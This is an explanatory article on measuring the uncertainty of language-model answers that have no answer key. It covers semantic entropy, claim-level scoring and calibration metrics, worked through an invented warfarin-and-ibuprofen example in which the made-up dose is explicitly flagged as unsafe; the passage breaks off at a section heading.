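# Uncertainty estimation for open-ended AI answers that have no verifiable ground truth

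## What confidence can mean when there is no answer key

Uncertainty estimation methods score how likely a language model's answer, or part of it, is to be wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers can't use tone to tell them apart. If the scores tracked errors, a service could use them to hold back doubtful answers or pass them to a person. Researchers developed most of these methods on short factual questions, where a program can check the answer against a ground truth, the record of what is correct. Medical and legal questions seldom have a ground truth. Their answers also tend to run to several sentences and contain several claims, where a claim is the smallest statement someone could judge by itself.

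Take an invented case. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The answer makes four claims:

- **A.** Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.
- **B.** Paracetamol is usually the preferred painkiller for people on warfarin.
- **C.** Up to 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day is safe with warfarin.
- **D.** Call your clinic before you take anything new.

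Claim C and its figure are made up for this example, and nobody should act on them. Claim A is correct. According to the NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, ibuprofen increases the chance of bleeding, and patients on warfarin should not take it unless a doctor has agreed. Claim B is also correct, but the chatbot left out a condition. The NHS advises taking the lowest dose of paracetamol that controls the pain, because more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days may slow clotting. SDCEP's *Bleeding tendencies*, a set of Scottish prescribing notes for dentists, agrees on both points and gives the reason that paracetamol neither affects platelets nor causes bleeding in the stomach.

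Nothing in the wording separates C from its neighbours. If anything, the exact figure makes it look better researched.

### Why the key is missing

For some claims, such as A and B, the truth is on record but nobody consults it at the moment of answering. Anyone could check these two against the NHS page in a minute, but a chatbot that works from its training alone can't look at the page, and the patient asked because they didn't have it open. A confidence of 90% then has its ordinary meaning, a 90% chance that a check would find the claim correct. Facts of this sort can change after the model is trained, though. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of how many goals a footballer has scored this year. The true number rises while the model's answer stays the same, and the confidence score doesn't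 reflect the change.

Claim C is harder to check. It conflicts with the NHS instruction if read as a blanket statement, but the NHS page does not list the figure in order to refute it. Whether this particular patient could take some ibuprofen does have an answer. According to the SDCEP notes, the two drugs are occasionally necessary together, with something to protect the stomach. A doctor or pharmacist would have to work out the answer from the patient's history, which takes time even for people with the right training. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals reviewed disputed passages from chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and in 12% of their judgements they reported needing more research before they could decide. A confidence score on claim C therefore predicts the result of a check that will almost never happen, since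 nobody is going to pay a pharmacist to read every reply.

Claim D is an instruction, so it isn't true or false in the ordinary sense. The NHS does tell warfarin patients to check with a doctor or pharmacist before taking any new medicine, and the UK medicines regulator gives the same advice in MHRA's *Warfarin*, a notice that followed the death of a patient who had taken warfarin with the painkiller tramadol. Still, one clinician could find D too cautious for someone who only wants a paracetamol tonight, and another could find it too mild. "80% confident" might mean that guidance probably supports the advice, or that four clinicians in five would endorse it. A method has to pick one of these meanings before anyone can test it.

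Competent experts disagree about such sentences fairly often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who had marked chatbot replies to health questions against written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The data give little support to the explanation that medicine itself is uncertain. Where other physicians had tagged the question as medically ambiguous, the graders split on 13.4% of cases, compared with 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Where the question lacked context or was unclearly phrased, they split on 28.0%, so some of the disagreement would probably go away if the patient said more. It is unclear how much, because the tags account for only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so inconsistency by individual physicians may explain a good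 part of the rest.

In 94% of those cases exactly two physicians did the grading, so most splits are one against one, with no majority. If a benchmark forces such cases into "right" and "wrong", its labels depend partly on which physicians were asked. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, a real expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

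### One score for the whole answer

The simplest option is for a chatbot to show the patient a single confidence score for the entire reply. That score has two natural interpretations, and neither works well here.

The confidence number could be the chance that everything in the reply is correct. If each claim is 90% likely to be right and the claims are independent, an answer of four claims is entirely right with probability 0.9⁴, about 66%, and an answer of eight claims with probability 43%, so longer answers look less trustworthy simply because they are longer. Or the number could be the expected share of correct claims. This measure counts every claim equally, so the warfarin reply does fairly well, with two of its three checkable claims correct. It would do just as well if C, the claim that could put the patient in hospital, were instead a harmless mistake about the year warfarin came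 on the market.

A human grader's overall rating of an answer is also a weak guide to the quality of its parts. Cecil and Freedman's annotators rated each reply on a three-point scale, first overall and then section by section, with experts and fact-checkers settling the disputed sections. Among the 217 replies with three or more sections, most of those with the top overall rating had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half their sections. The correlation between overall rating and share of faulty sections was −0.39, where a perfect match would give −1. Not all of these errors were dangerous, since the reviewers could also count a bad citation or a missing fact.

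Kang and colleagues call a single score for a long response "both impractical and undesirable". Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) reach the same view in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. Their example is the question "Who is George Orwell?", which calls for a dozen facts, whereas "Who wrote *1984*?" calls for one. Both groups favour claim decomposition, or splitting the answer into claims and scoring each.

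### Doubt about a fact, or several good answers

When a user asks the chatbot the warfarin question several times, it may suggest paracetamol, then a heat pack, then a call to the clinic. The answers could vary because the chatbot lacks relevant information or because all three suggestions are sensible.

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define confidence as the probability that a specific answer is correct, and uncertainty as how widely belief is spread over all the possible answers. For a question with one right answer, high confidence roughly corresponds to low uncertainty. An older distinction from statistics separates uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the question and would remain however much the model learned. *Uncertainty as Feature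 Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can have no epistemic uncertainty about the answer and still produce several valid responses.

A question can have several valid answers because the asker has left out relevant details. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Recommend me a good book", which doesn't specify the asker's age, interests or language. Even a fully specified question can have any number of valid answers, from one for a country's current capital to an unlimited number for a poem on a given theme.

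*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods based on agreement can assign too little confidence to a correct answer when other answers are also correct. Suppose a model is asked twenty times for the active ingredient in Tylenol and says acetaminophen (the American name for paracetamol) eighteen times. Measuring agreement gives that answer a confidence of 0.9, which is about right. If the model is then asked twenty times for an over-the-counter headache drug and names acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times, confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3, even though eighteen of the twenty answers are again correct.

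The effect also appeared across 12,000 factual questions the group wrote, each with one, two, four or six correct answers, such as "Name one person who received this award between these years". With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one answer to 61.7% on those with six, while confidence based on agreement among its answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The effect was stronger in larger models, presumably because they have more correct answers to alternate between. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer was true gave steadier scores, but these were worse overall at separating right answers from wrong ones. The experiment was possible because every question had a complete list of correct answers. There is no such list for advice on a sore back, so nobody can say how much of the variation in the chatbot's suggestions is legitimate.

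A method that treats agreement as knowledge can also make the opposite mistake, scoring a stock reply as near certain. Hu and colleagues collect evidence that models often give one such reply where a wide range would be reasonable, for example by answering survey questions on politics and morality with almost no variation. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore a useful warning for claim A, but the patient can learn very little from it when the question is "what could I try instead?"

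### Calibration and discrimination

If each claim has a confidence and a mark, the confidences can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give right claims higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers. The table contains claims A, B and C, plus seven invented claims from other replies about warfarin. The confidences are also invented, and the marks follow the NHS page. Claim D is omitted because it has no mark.

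| Claim | Confidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A: ibuprofen with warfarin raises bleeding risk | 0.9 | right |
| B: paracetamol is usually preferred | 0.9 | right |
| C: 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day is safe | 0.9 | wrong |
| Amiodarone, a heart drug, can affect warfarin | 0.9 | right |
| Erythromycin, an antibiotic, can affect warfarin | 0.6 | right |
| Tramadol can affect warfarin | 0.6 | right |
| Miconazole gel does not affect warfarin | 0.6 | wrong |
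| Aspirin is fine without asking a doctor | 0.6 | wrong |
| St John's wort is safe with warfarin | 0.2 | wrong |
| You can start vitamin K supplements without checking | 0.2 | wrong |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts claims into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

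ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − confidence|

Three of the four claims at 0.9 confidence are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. Two of the four claims at 0.6 are right, a gap of 0.10. Neither of the two claims at 0.2 is right, a gap of 0.20. Weighting each gap by its share of the ten claims gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14, where zero is best.

Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim gets a higher uncertainty score (here, a lower confidence) than a randomly chosen right one. Five right and five wrong claims make 25 pairs. The wrong claim has the lower confidence in 16 of them. Seven are ties, which count half. In the other two, wrong claim C has higher confidence than the correct claims about erythromycin and tramadol. The AUROC is therefore (16 + 3.5) ÷ 25 = 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing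 and 1.0 is perfect.

A third measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it responds to both properties. Here it is 0.196, and zero is again the best value. Claim C accounts for about two fifths of the score because squaring gives the most weight to confident errors.

The two properties can come apart completely. Give all ten claims a confidence of 0.5 and the ECE drops to zero, since half of them are right, but the scores no longer distinguish anything and AUROC is 0.5. Halve every confidence in the table instead and AUROC stays at 0.78 while the ECE worsens to 0.22. Real models show the same split. When Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical exam questions, the best AUROC went to the small Llama-3.2-3B, which was also among the worst calibrated. (Their scores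 came from semantic entropy, a measure of how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings.)

Which property matters depends on the use. A clinic that has time to review the most doubtful tenth of its chatbot's replies needs only a good ranking. A patient who reads "90%" next to a dose needs answers with that label to be right about 90% of the time. The second need is harder to meet because, as Kang and colleagues note, the raw output of most methods isn't a probability, and converting it into one requires reference data.

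### Every test needs a stand-in for truth

Calculating any of these figures takes more than the confidence column, because a person or a program also has to mark the answers. This is easy on a multiple-choice test. With free text, as *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) explains, the possible answers are unbounded and correctness depends on meaning, so there is no simple way to mark an answer from its wording.

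Many methods need no labelled answers to produce a score, but checking whether the scores are any good still requires some standard of correctness. Of the 19 methods that Bakman and colleagues compared, 17 work without labelled answers, yet the group needed reference answers to evaluate them. On short questions, it also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each reply matched the reference. Testoni and Calixto used an exam key. Their models wrote long answers, but only the letter of the chosen option counted towards accuracy, so an answer with the right letter was marked correct even if it contained a false sentence. Cecil and Freedman paid professionals to judge the replies. These standards test slightly different things: whether the reply agrees with a stored text, whether it picks the listed option, or whether a professional would object to it.

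The choice can change the result. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that replacing exact text matching with human marks reversed which confidence rules looked better. In the ten-claim example, suppose the grader has no NHS page to check and lets the invented dose pass. The patient's reply is the same, but changing that one mark from wrong to right improves the ECE from 0.14 to 0.12, the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.116 and AUROC from 0.78 to 0.92.

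## Measuring agreement in meaning across repeated answers

In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, the measure of spread in meaning that Testoni and Calixto used on clinical exam questions. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. Calculating it requires only the model, the question and a second model that compares the answers, without labelled answers or reference text. That makes it an obvious candidate for medical and legal questions, and researchers judge most newer methods by whether they outperform it.

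### From ten answers to one number

Suppose the patient on warfarin asks only whether ibuprofen is all right. The calculation has four steps.

1. The program puts the question to the model several times with randomness switched on. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1, where temperature is the setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. They drew one more at 0.1 to stand for the model's best answer, and marked that one right or wrong.
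2. A second model, the judge, compares the answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
3. The program estimates the probability of each group. In the simplest version this is the group's share of the ten answers.
4. It computes the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p.

Entailment has to hold in both directions, because entailment in one direction shows only that one answer is more specific than the other. "No, it raises the risk of bleeding" entails "No", but "No" doesn't entail anything about bleeding, so the two answers go into different groups. Entailment also has to be judged with the question included. "Paris" by itself isn't a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

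Say that seven of the ten answers are no, because of the bleeding risk, two give 1,200 mg a day as a safe limit, and one puts the limit at 400 mg. (All ten are invented.) The groups have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. The score would be 0 if all ten answers shared a meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, if no two did. An entropy over exact wordings would reach 2.30 much more easily, since ten differently phrased versions of "no" are enough.

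The score of 0.80 applies to the question as a whole, so a patient who received one of the two 1,200 mg answers would see the same score as a patient who received one of the seven refusals. The share of samples in each answer's group, 0.2 against 0.7, would distinguish the two cases. Ten samples can also miss a rare answer. If the model gives some dangerous answer one time in twenty, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten samples will contain it.

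Counting answers in this way is the discrete version. The other version uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own text. A language model writes in tokens, often three or four characters long, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. The program adds up the answer probabilities within each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. If two wordings of "no" have probabilities 0.04 and 0.02, and one wording of "yes, a little is fine" has 0.02, the groups total 0.06 and 0.02. These rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.56. Counting the same three answers gives a two-to-one split and an entropy of 0.64.

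The second version is sensitive to answer length, because multiplying more token probabilities gives a smaller product. Five tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.59, and twenty have 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them. They say this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. The discrete version avoids the problem because it uses only the text of the answers. It therefore also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable, and it did about as well in the team's tests.

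### From disagreement to error

The score is calculated without checking whether any answer is true. Using it as a warning therefore assumes that a model that has learned the answer will keep giving it, and that a model that hasn't will give a different answer on each run. Farquhar and colleagues call the second model's errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

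The group tested the assumption on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple arithmetic. They used six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and withheld the background passages supplied with some questions, because otherwise the models made too few mistakes to study. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states.

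These results date from 2024 and come from models far weaker than today's, giving answers of about one sentence. For whole paragraphs, the group first split the text into claims. The results show that disagreement accompanied error more often than not on questions with one short answer. The table gives three invented cases for the warfarin patient, and the assumption fails in two of them.

| Ten sampled answers | Sizes of groups | Semantic entropy | Wrong answers |
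|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day is safe", every time | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No; up to 1,200 mg; up to 400 mg | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Five sensible suggestions for a sore back | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.61 | 0 |

A clinic that ranked these by semantic entropy would review the harmless set first and the worst set last.

### Errors that the model repeats

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. A dose that many web pages give for healthy adults could easily turn up in all ten answers to a patient on warfarin. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't help with such errors. They argue that arbitrary errors, which vary from answer to answer, must be the main kind, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can detect both kinds.

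That may be less true of better models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from four open models on trivia and science questions, drew 15 more answers to each question, and separated the errors on which every answer agreed from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is roughly chance and often worse. The way they selected the repeated errors made a poor result almost inevitable, because wrong answers that never vary look more certain than right answers that sometimes vary.

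Their count of how often each kind of error occurs is more informative. It covered nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Varying errors were much rarer in the larger models than in the small ones, but repeated errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make. AUROC is an average over pairs of wrong and right answers, so the effect on it is easy to estimate. Suppose it is 0.9 for varying errors and 0.5 for repeated ones. The overall figure is then 0.80 if a quarter of a model's errors are repeated, and 0.60 if three quarters are.

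Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which could exaggerate the problem because answers vary less than at the temperature of 1 used in the *Nature* paper, so more errors would count as repeated. Their results may also be dated, since all their models come from 2024. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time, so a second model might expose many errors that more samples from the first would not.

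TruthfulQA is a harder test, with 817 questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drew five answers per question and grouped answers that entailed each other. Average semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Both are close to zero, since one dissenting answer in five gives 0.50 by simple counting. Incorrect answers varied slightly more, but semantic entropy distinguished them from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. Probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal state, scored 0.77 to 0.92. In a direct comparison on four models, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

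The test conditions favoured the probes, however. Cho and colleagues trained them on TruthfulQA's own labels and had them score ready-made right and wrong answers, whereas semantic entropy was computed without labels from only five samples at temperature 0.7. The result suggests that the internal state can carry information about correctness that the model's answers don't show, but it doesn't mean that probes are better in general. On three more ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the 0.91 to 0.97 from its internal state. Cho and colleagues report no semantic entropy scores on those sets, so the finding of similar scores covers only one of the methods that use a model's output.

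### Good answers that differ

As with the headache drugs earlier, the variety among the good sore-back suggestions in the third row looks like doubt. Their score, ln 5, is twice that of the split over ibuprofen, so any threshold low enough to flag the ibuprofen answers would flag these too. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and entropy alone cannot separate them.

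This can happen even when a question has one right answer. In an example from the paper, Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both are correct, but "1998" doesn't entail the exact date, so the method put the answers in two groups and flagged a confabulation.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, repair this case with a score called Logical Graph Uncertainty. It uses two kinds of verdict that semantic entropy discards: entailment in one direction only, and contradiction. The program first forms the usual groups. Where a specific answer entails a more general one, it adds the general answer's probability to the specific one, and it keeps only the most specific answers. After rescaling the probabilities it computes their entropy, then multiplies by one plus the share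 of pairs among those answers that contradict each other:

LGU = (1 + share of contradicting pairs) × entropy over the most specific answers.

If six answers are "No, it raises the risk of bleeding" and four are a bare "No", semantic entropy is 0.67. The longer answer entails the bare "No", so only one specific answer remains and the new score is 0, as it should be. Contradictions raise the score. The three ibuprofen answers in the 7/2/1 split all contradict each other, so their score doubles from 0.80 to 1.60.

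The sore-back suggestions stay at 1.61 because none of them entails or contradicts another, so there is nothing to merge or penalise. The doubling brings the bad set almost level with the good one, but the good one still scores slightly worse. Crediting the most specific answer is also risky. Suppose nine answers are "Paracetamol is fine" and the tenth is "Paracetamol is fine, eight tablets a day for as long as you need", which goes against NHS advice. The tenth entails the other nine, so the score is 0, and the nine harmless answers count as support for a dose that none of them mentions. Semantic entropy would at least give 0.33.

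Dong and colleagues tested the method with eight open models on four sets of short questions. Its gains over semantic entropy were moderate, at up to 0.07 in AUROC, and came mostly where many of the sampled answers entailed one another. The method scored best in roughly half of the 96 comparisons across models, question sets and metrics.

### Degrees of similarity

Another group of methods drops the idea that two answers either mean the same or don't. Nikitin and colleagues proposed kernel language entropy in 2024. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the program fills a square table with the similarities between answers (or groups of answers), scales it so that the diagonal sums to one, and computes

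KLE = −Σ λ ln λ,

where the λ are the table's eigenvalues, which here act like the probabilities of separate underlying meanings. For two equally common answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. When the answers have nothing in common, s is 0 and the entropy is 0.69, the same as semantic entropy. At a similarity of 0.8 it falls to 0.33, and at 1 it is zero.

*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a practical reason for wanting such a scale. Longer answers are less likely to match each other in every detail. When Llama-3.1-8B answered general-knowledge questions, the number of groups rose with the length of the answers (rank correlation 0.83). Once every answer forms its own group, discrete semantic entropy is at its maximum (2.30 for ten answers) whatever the question, so it can no longer distinguish one question from another.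 This happened with answers averaging only four or five words, so the problem should be much worse for advice that runs to several sentences.

Their alternative does without groups:

score = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ).

Here f is the similarity of two answers, and τ controls how much more weight close matches get than distant ones. The score is higher when more of the answers are unlike the others. If f takes only two values, one for "same" and one for "different", the formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy. On average, the score performed better than semantic entropy and kernel language entropy on five question sets with two models, and also on summaries and translations. All the tests used single sentences.

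Similarity is a risky substitute for meaning when a sentence contains a dose. "Up to 1,200 mg a day is safe" and "Up to 400 mg a day is safe" share seven of their eight words, so word overlap, one of the measures that Nguyen and colleagues consider, rates them as 88% alike. An entailment judge might also confuse the two sentences, but it is at least meant to detect that they conflict. If a scale treats them as near-duplicates, the uncertainty estimate will be low even though they disagree about the dose, which is the detail that could hurt the patient.

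*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) also groups answers by meaning, but it compares them using embeddings instead of a judge. Each embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer together with its question, and texts of similar meaning are placed close together. The method then forms compact groups around representative answers, which a person can read to see why the score is high. On four open models of about 7 billion parameters and five question sets, it had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 settings. Many of the margins were tiny. For Falcon-7B on biomedical questions, it scored 0.834 and ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.831.

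The new method was also tuned on answers already marked right or wrong, which semantic entropy doesn't need. For each model and question set, Raveendran and colleagues chose the grouping thresholds that gave the highest AUROC on those answers. A clinic without marked answers would have to guess how tight the groups should be. The method needs token probabilities too, so it can't be used with some commercial models.

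### When the judge makes mistakes

Semantic entropy is only as accurate as the judge's verdicts. Suppose all ten answers mean the same, and the judge misses 5% of true matches, independently each time. The program compares the other nine answers with the first, and the chance that all nine pass is 0.95⁹, or 63%. In the other 37% of cases, the score is above zero even though the answers agree. It is typically 0.33, which results when the judge wrongly separates one answer from the rest. A false match is more dangerous because it hides real disagreement, as when the judge treats doses of 400 mg and 1,200 mg as equivalent.

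With enough answers, one can correct for such mistakes without sorting the answers correctly. For example, a judge might mark 90% of matching pairs and 10% of non-matching pairs as equivalent. In the 7/2/1 case, two fresh answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so over many pairs this judge will mark about 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 53.2% as equivalent. Anyone who knows the two error rates can work back from 53.2% to 0.54. A similar correction for sets of three answers gives the probability that all three match, which is 0.352. If there are at most three meanings, only the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fit both figures, and the entropy can be calculated from them.

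Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, prove how far this approach can go when the judge is barely better than chance. Let n be the number of answers, K the largest possible number of meanings, and Δ the judge's edge, the difference between its rates of marking matching and non-matching pairs as equivalent (0.8 in the example above). They let the edge shrink as the number of answers grows. The entropy can be estimated reliably exactly when

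N = n^K × Δ^(2K−2)

grows without limit. If the edge shrinks like n^(−γ), this means that γ must stay below K/(2K−2), which is 3/4 for three meanings and 5/8 for five. More possible meanings therefore demand a better judge. For three meanings, part of this range lies where no method can identify the meaning of an individual answer better than by always guessing the commonest one. The overall spread is recoverable there even though the groups are not.

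The estimate improves more slowly with N when more of the meanings might be rare. If none can be rare, the worst-case squared error is proportional to 1/N, so a hundredfold increase in N cuts it to about a hundredth. The same increase cuts the error only to about a tenth if two meanings might be rare, and to about a third if four might be. This slower improvement is a problem for medical questions, where the rare answer may be the one that matters.

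Real judges are also uneven, for example because they handle short answers better than long ones. A second paper by Yu and Liu (2026), *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, models a judge that recognises matches more readily for some meanings than for others. For three meanings, the limit on γ then drops from 3/4 to 5/8, the same limit as for five meanings and an even judge. The drop occurs even when the uneven judge is at least as good as the even one on every meaning, and even when its sensitivities are known exactly. Knowing them doesn't help with any one verdict, because nobody knows which meaning the answers being compared have. The hardest cases also change, from those with rare meanings to those in which every meaning is common.

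Judges may also confuse some pairs of meanings more often than others, for example two different doses more often than a yes and a no. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) studies this case for three meanings and finds that such errors change the rate again, even when the error probabilities are known.

These theorems apply as the number of answers grows very large. They don't bound the error in an estimate from a clinic with only ten answers, which give 45 pairwise verdicts. To correct for the judge's mistakes, the clinic would need to know the judge's error rates on this kind of question, which means paying people to label pairs of medical answers as equivalent or not. Such labels are cheaper than verdicts on whether the advice is correct, but part of the appeal of semantic entropy was that it needed no labels.

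## Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Full replies to the warfarin patient will rarely match in every detail, so methods for long answers compare smaller pieces. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods in three stages. They split the answer into units, give each unit a confidence score, and combine the scores into one for the whole answer.

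A long answer can be scored by sentence or by claim. A simple program can find the sentences, but one false claim makes a whole sentence false, and the sentences in this study held about five claims each. When Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote short biographies, 72% of its claims were correct but only 46% of its sentences were. Most methods therefore use a language model to split the answer into claims. Bouchard and colleagues told theirs to write one fact per line, normally as subject, verb and object, and to repeat the subject's name instead of using a pronoun.

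### Counting the answers that support a claim

The simplest score is the share of sampled answers that entail the claim:

score(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ e(yⱼ, c).

Here m is the number of sampled answers, and e is 1 if answer yⱼ entails claim c and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the chatbot answers the warfarin question ten more times, with these invented results:

| Claim | Answers that support it | Score |
|---|---|---|
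| A: ibuprofen with warfarin raises bleeding risk | 10 | 1.0 |
| B: paracetamol is usually preferred | 8 | 0.8 |
| C: 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day is safe | 2 | 0.2 |
| D: call your clinic before taking anything new | 6 | 0.6 |

Claim C gets the lowest score, as it should. Like semantic entropy, though, this method misses errors that the model repeats every time.

A claim's score also falls when the sampled answers don't mention it. The four answers without D never mention the clinic, but they don't contradict D. A correct but optional detail can therefore score as low as an error.

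Versions of this method differ mainly in how they treat such silence. A small entailment model can replace the yes-or-no verdict with probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. Suppose these are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85 for an answer that never mentions the dose in C. Using the entailment probability alone gives a score of 0.10, while using one minus the contradiction probability gives 0.95. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score that divides the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities, which here gives 0.67. The paper measures entailment because an answer can avoid contradicting a sentence just by being irrelevant to it, but leaving out the "neither" probability partly brings that problem back.

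C's score depends heavily on which measure is used. If two answers clearly state the dose and eight don't mention it, C scores 0.28 on plain entailment, 0.73 on the ratio and 0.96 on the absence of contradiction. Bouchard and colleagues compared the three measures on claims in ten pairings of model and question set, and plain entailment did best in all ten.

Entailment models can also struggle with long passages. A variant called LUQ-PAIR therefore compares each sentence with the individual sentences of a sampled answer and keeps the best match. Applied to claims, the formula is

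score(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ max e(c′, c), taking the maximum over all claims c′ in answer yⱼ.

This works when a single sentence in the sampled answer supports the claim. Suppose an answer reads "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Drugs of that type raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin." Claim A follows from the two sentences together but from neither alone, so it gets no credit from this answer.

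### Turning the claim into a question

For paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues ask the model about each claim directly. They decided against regenerating the sentences one by one, because a new sentence might describe a person's family where the old one gave a profession. The model would then look unsure of the facts when it had only changed the order of topics. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into claims.
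2. It writes six questions that the claim could answer, avoiding yes-or-no questions.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy for each question, over the three new answers plus the original claim, and averages the six results.

The score for claim c is the average of H(q) over the six questions q, or score(c) = (1/6) Σ H(q). A high score means doubt, unlike a high share of supporting answers, which means confidence.

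For claim C, one question might be "How much ibuprofen a day is safe with warfarin?" If the new answers are "none", "none" and "400 mg", the original answer of 1,200 mg forms a third group. The groups have sizes 2, 1 and 1, and the entropy is 1.04 out of a possible 1.39. Every answer now has to address the dose, so an answer can't lower the score just by discussing something else. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, and when more than half of the replies contained a word such as "unknown", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum.

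The entropy calculation has to include the original claim as well as the new answers. Three new answers of "none" have an entropy of zero alone, and adding the original claim, which they contradict, raises it to 0.56. Bouchard and colleagues tested a version that compares the new answers only with each other, so a claim that all of them contradict could receive full confidence. This may have contributed to the weak results they report for the approach, although they attribute those results to the size of the claims.

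Farquhar and colleagues tried their version on biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-documented people. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Their version separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of its errors came from the second step, because the questions were sometimes about the wrong thing or missed an obvious part of the claim.

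### Claims and answers as a graph

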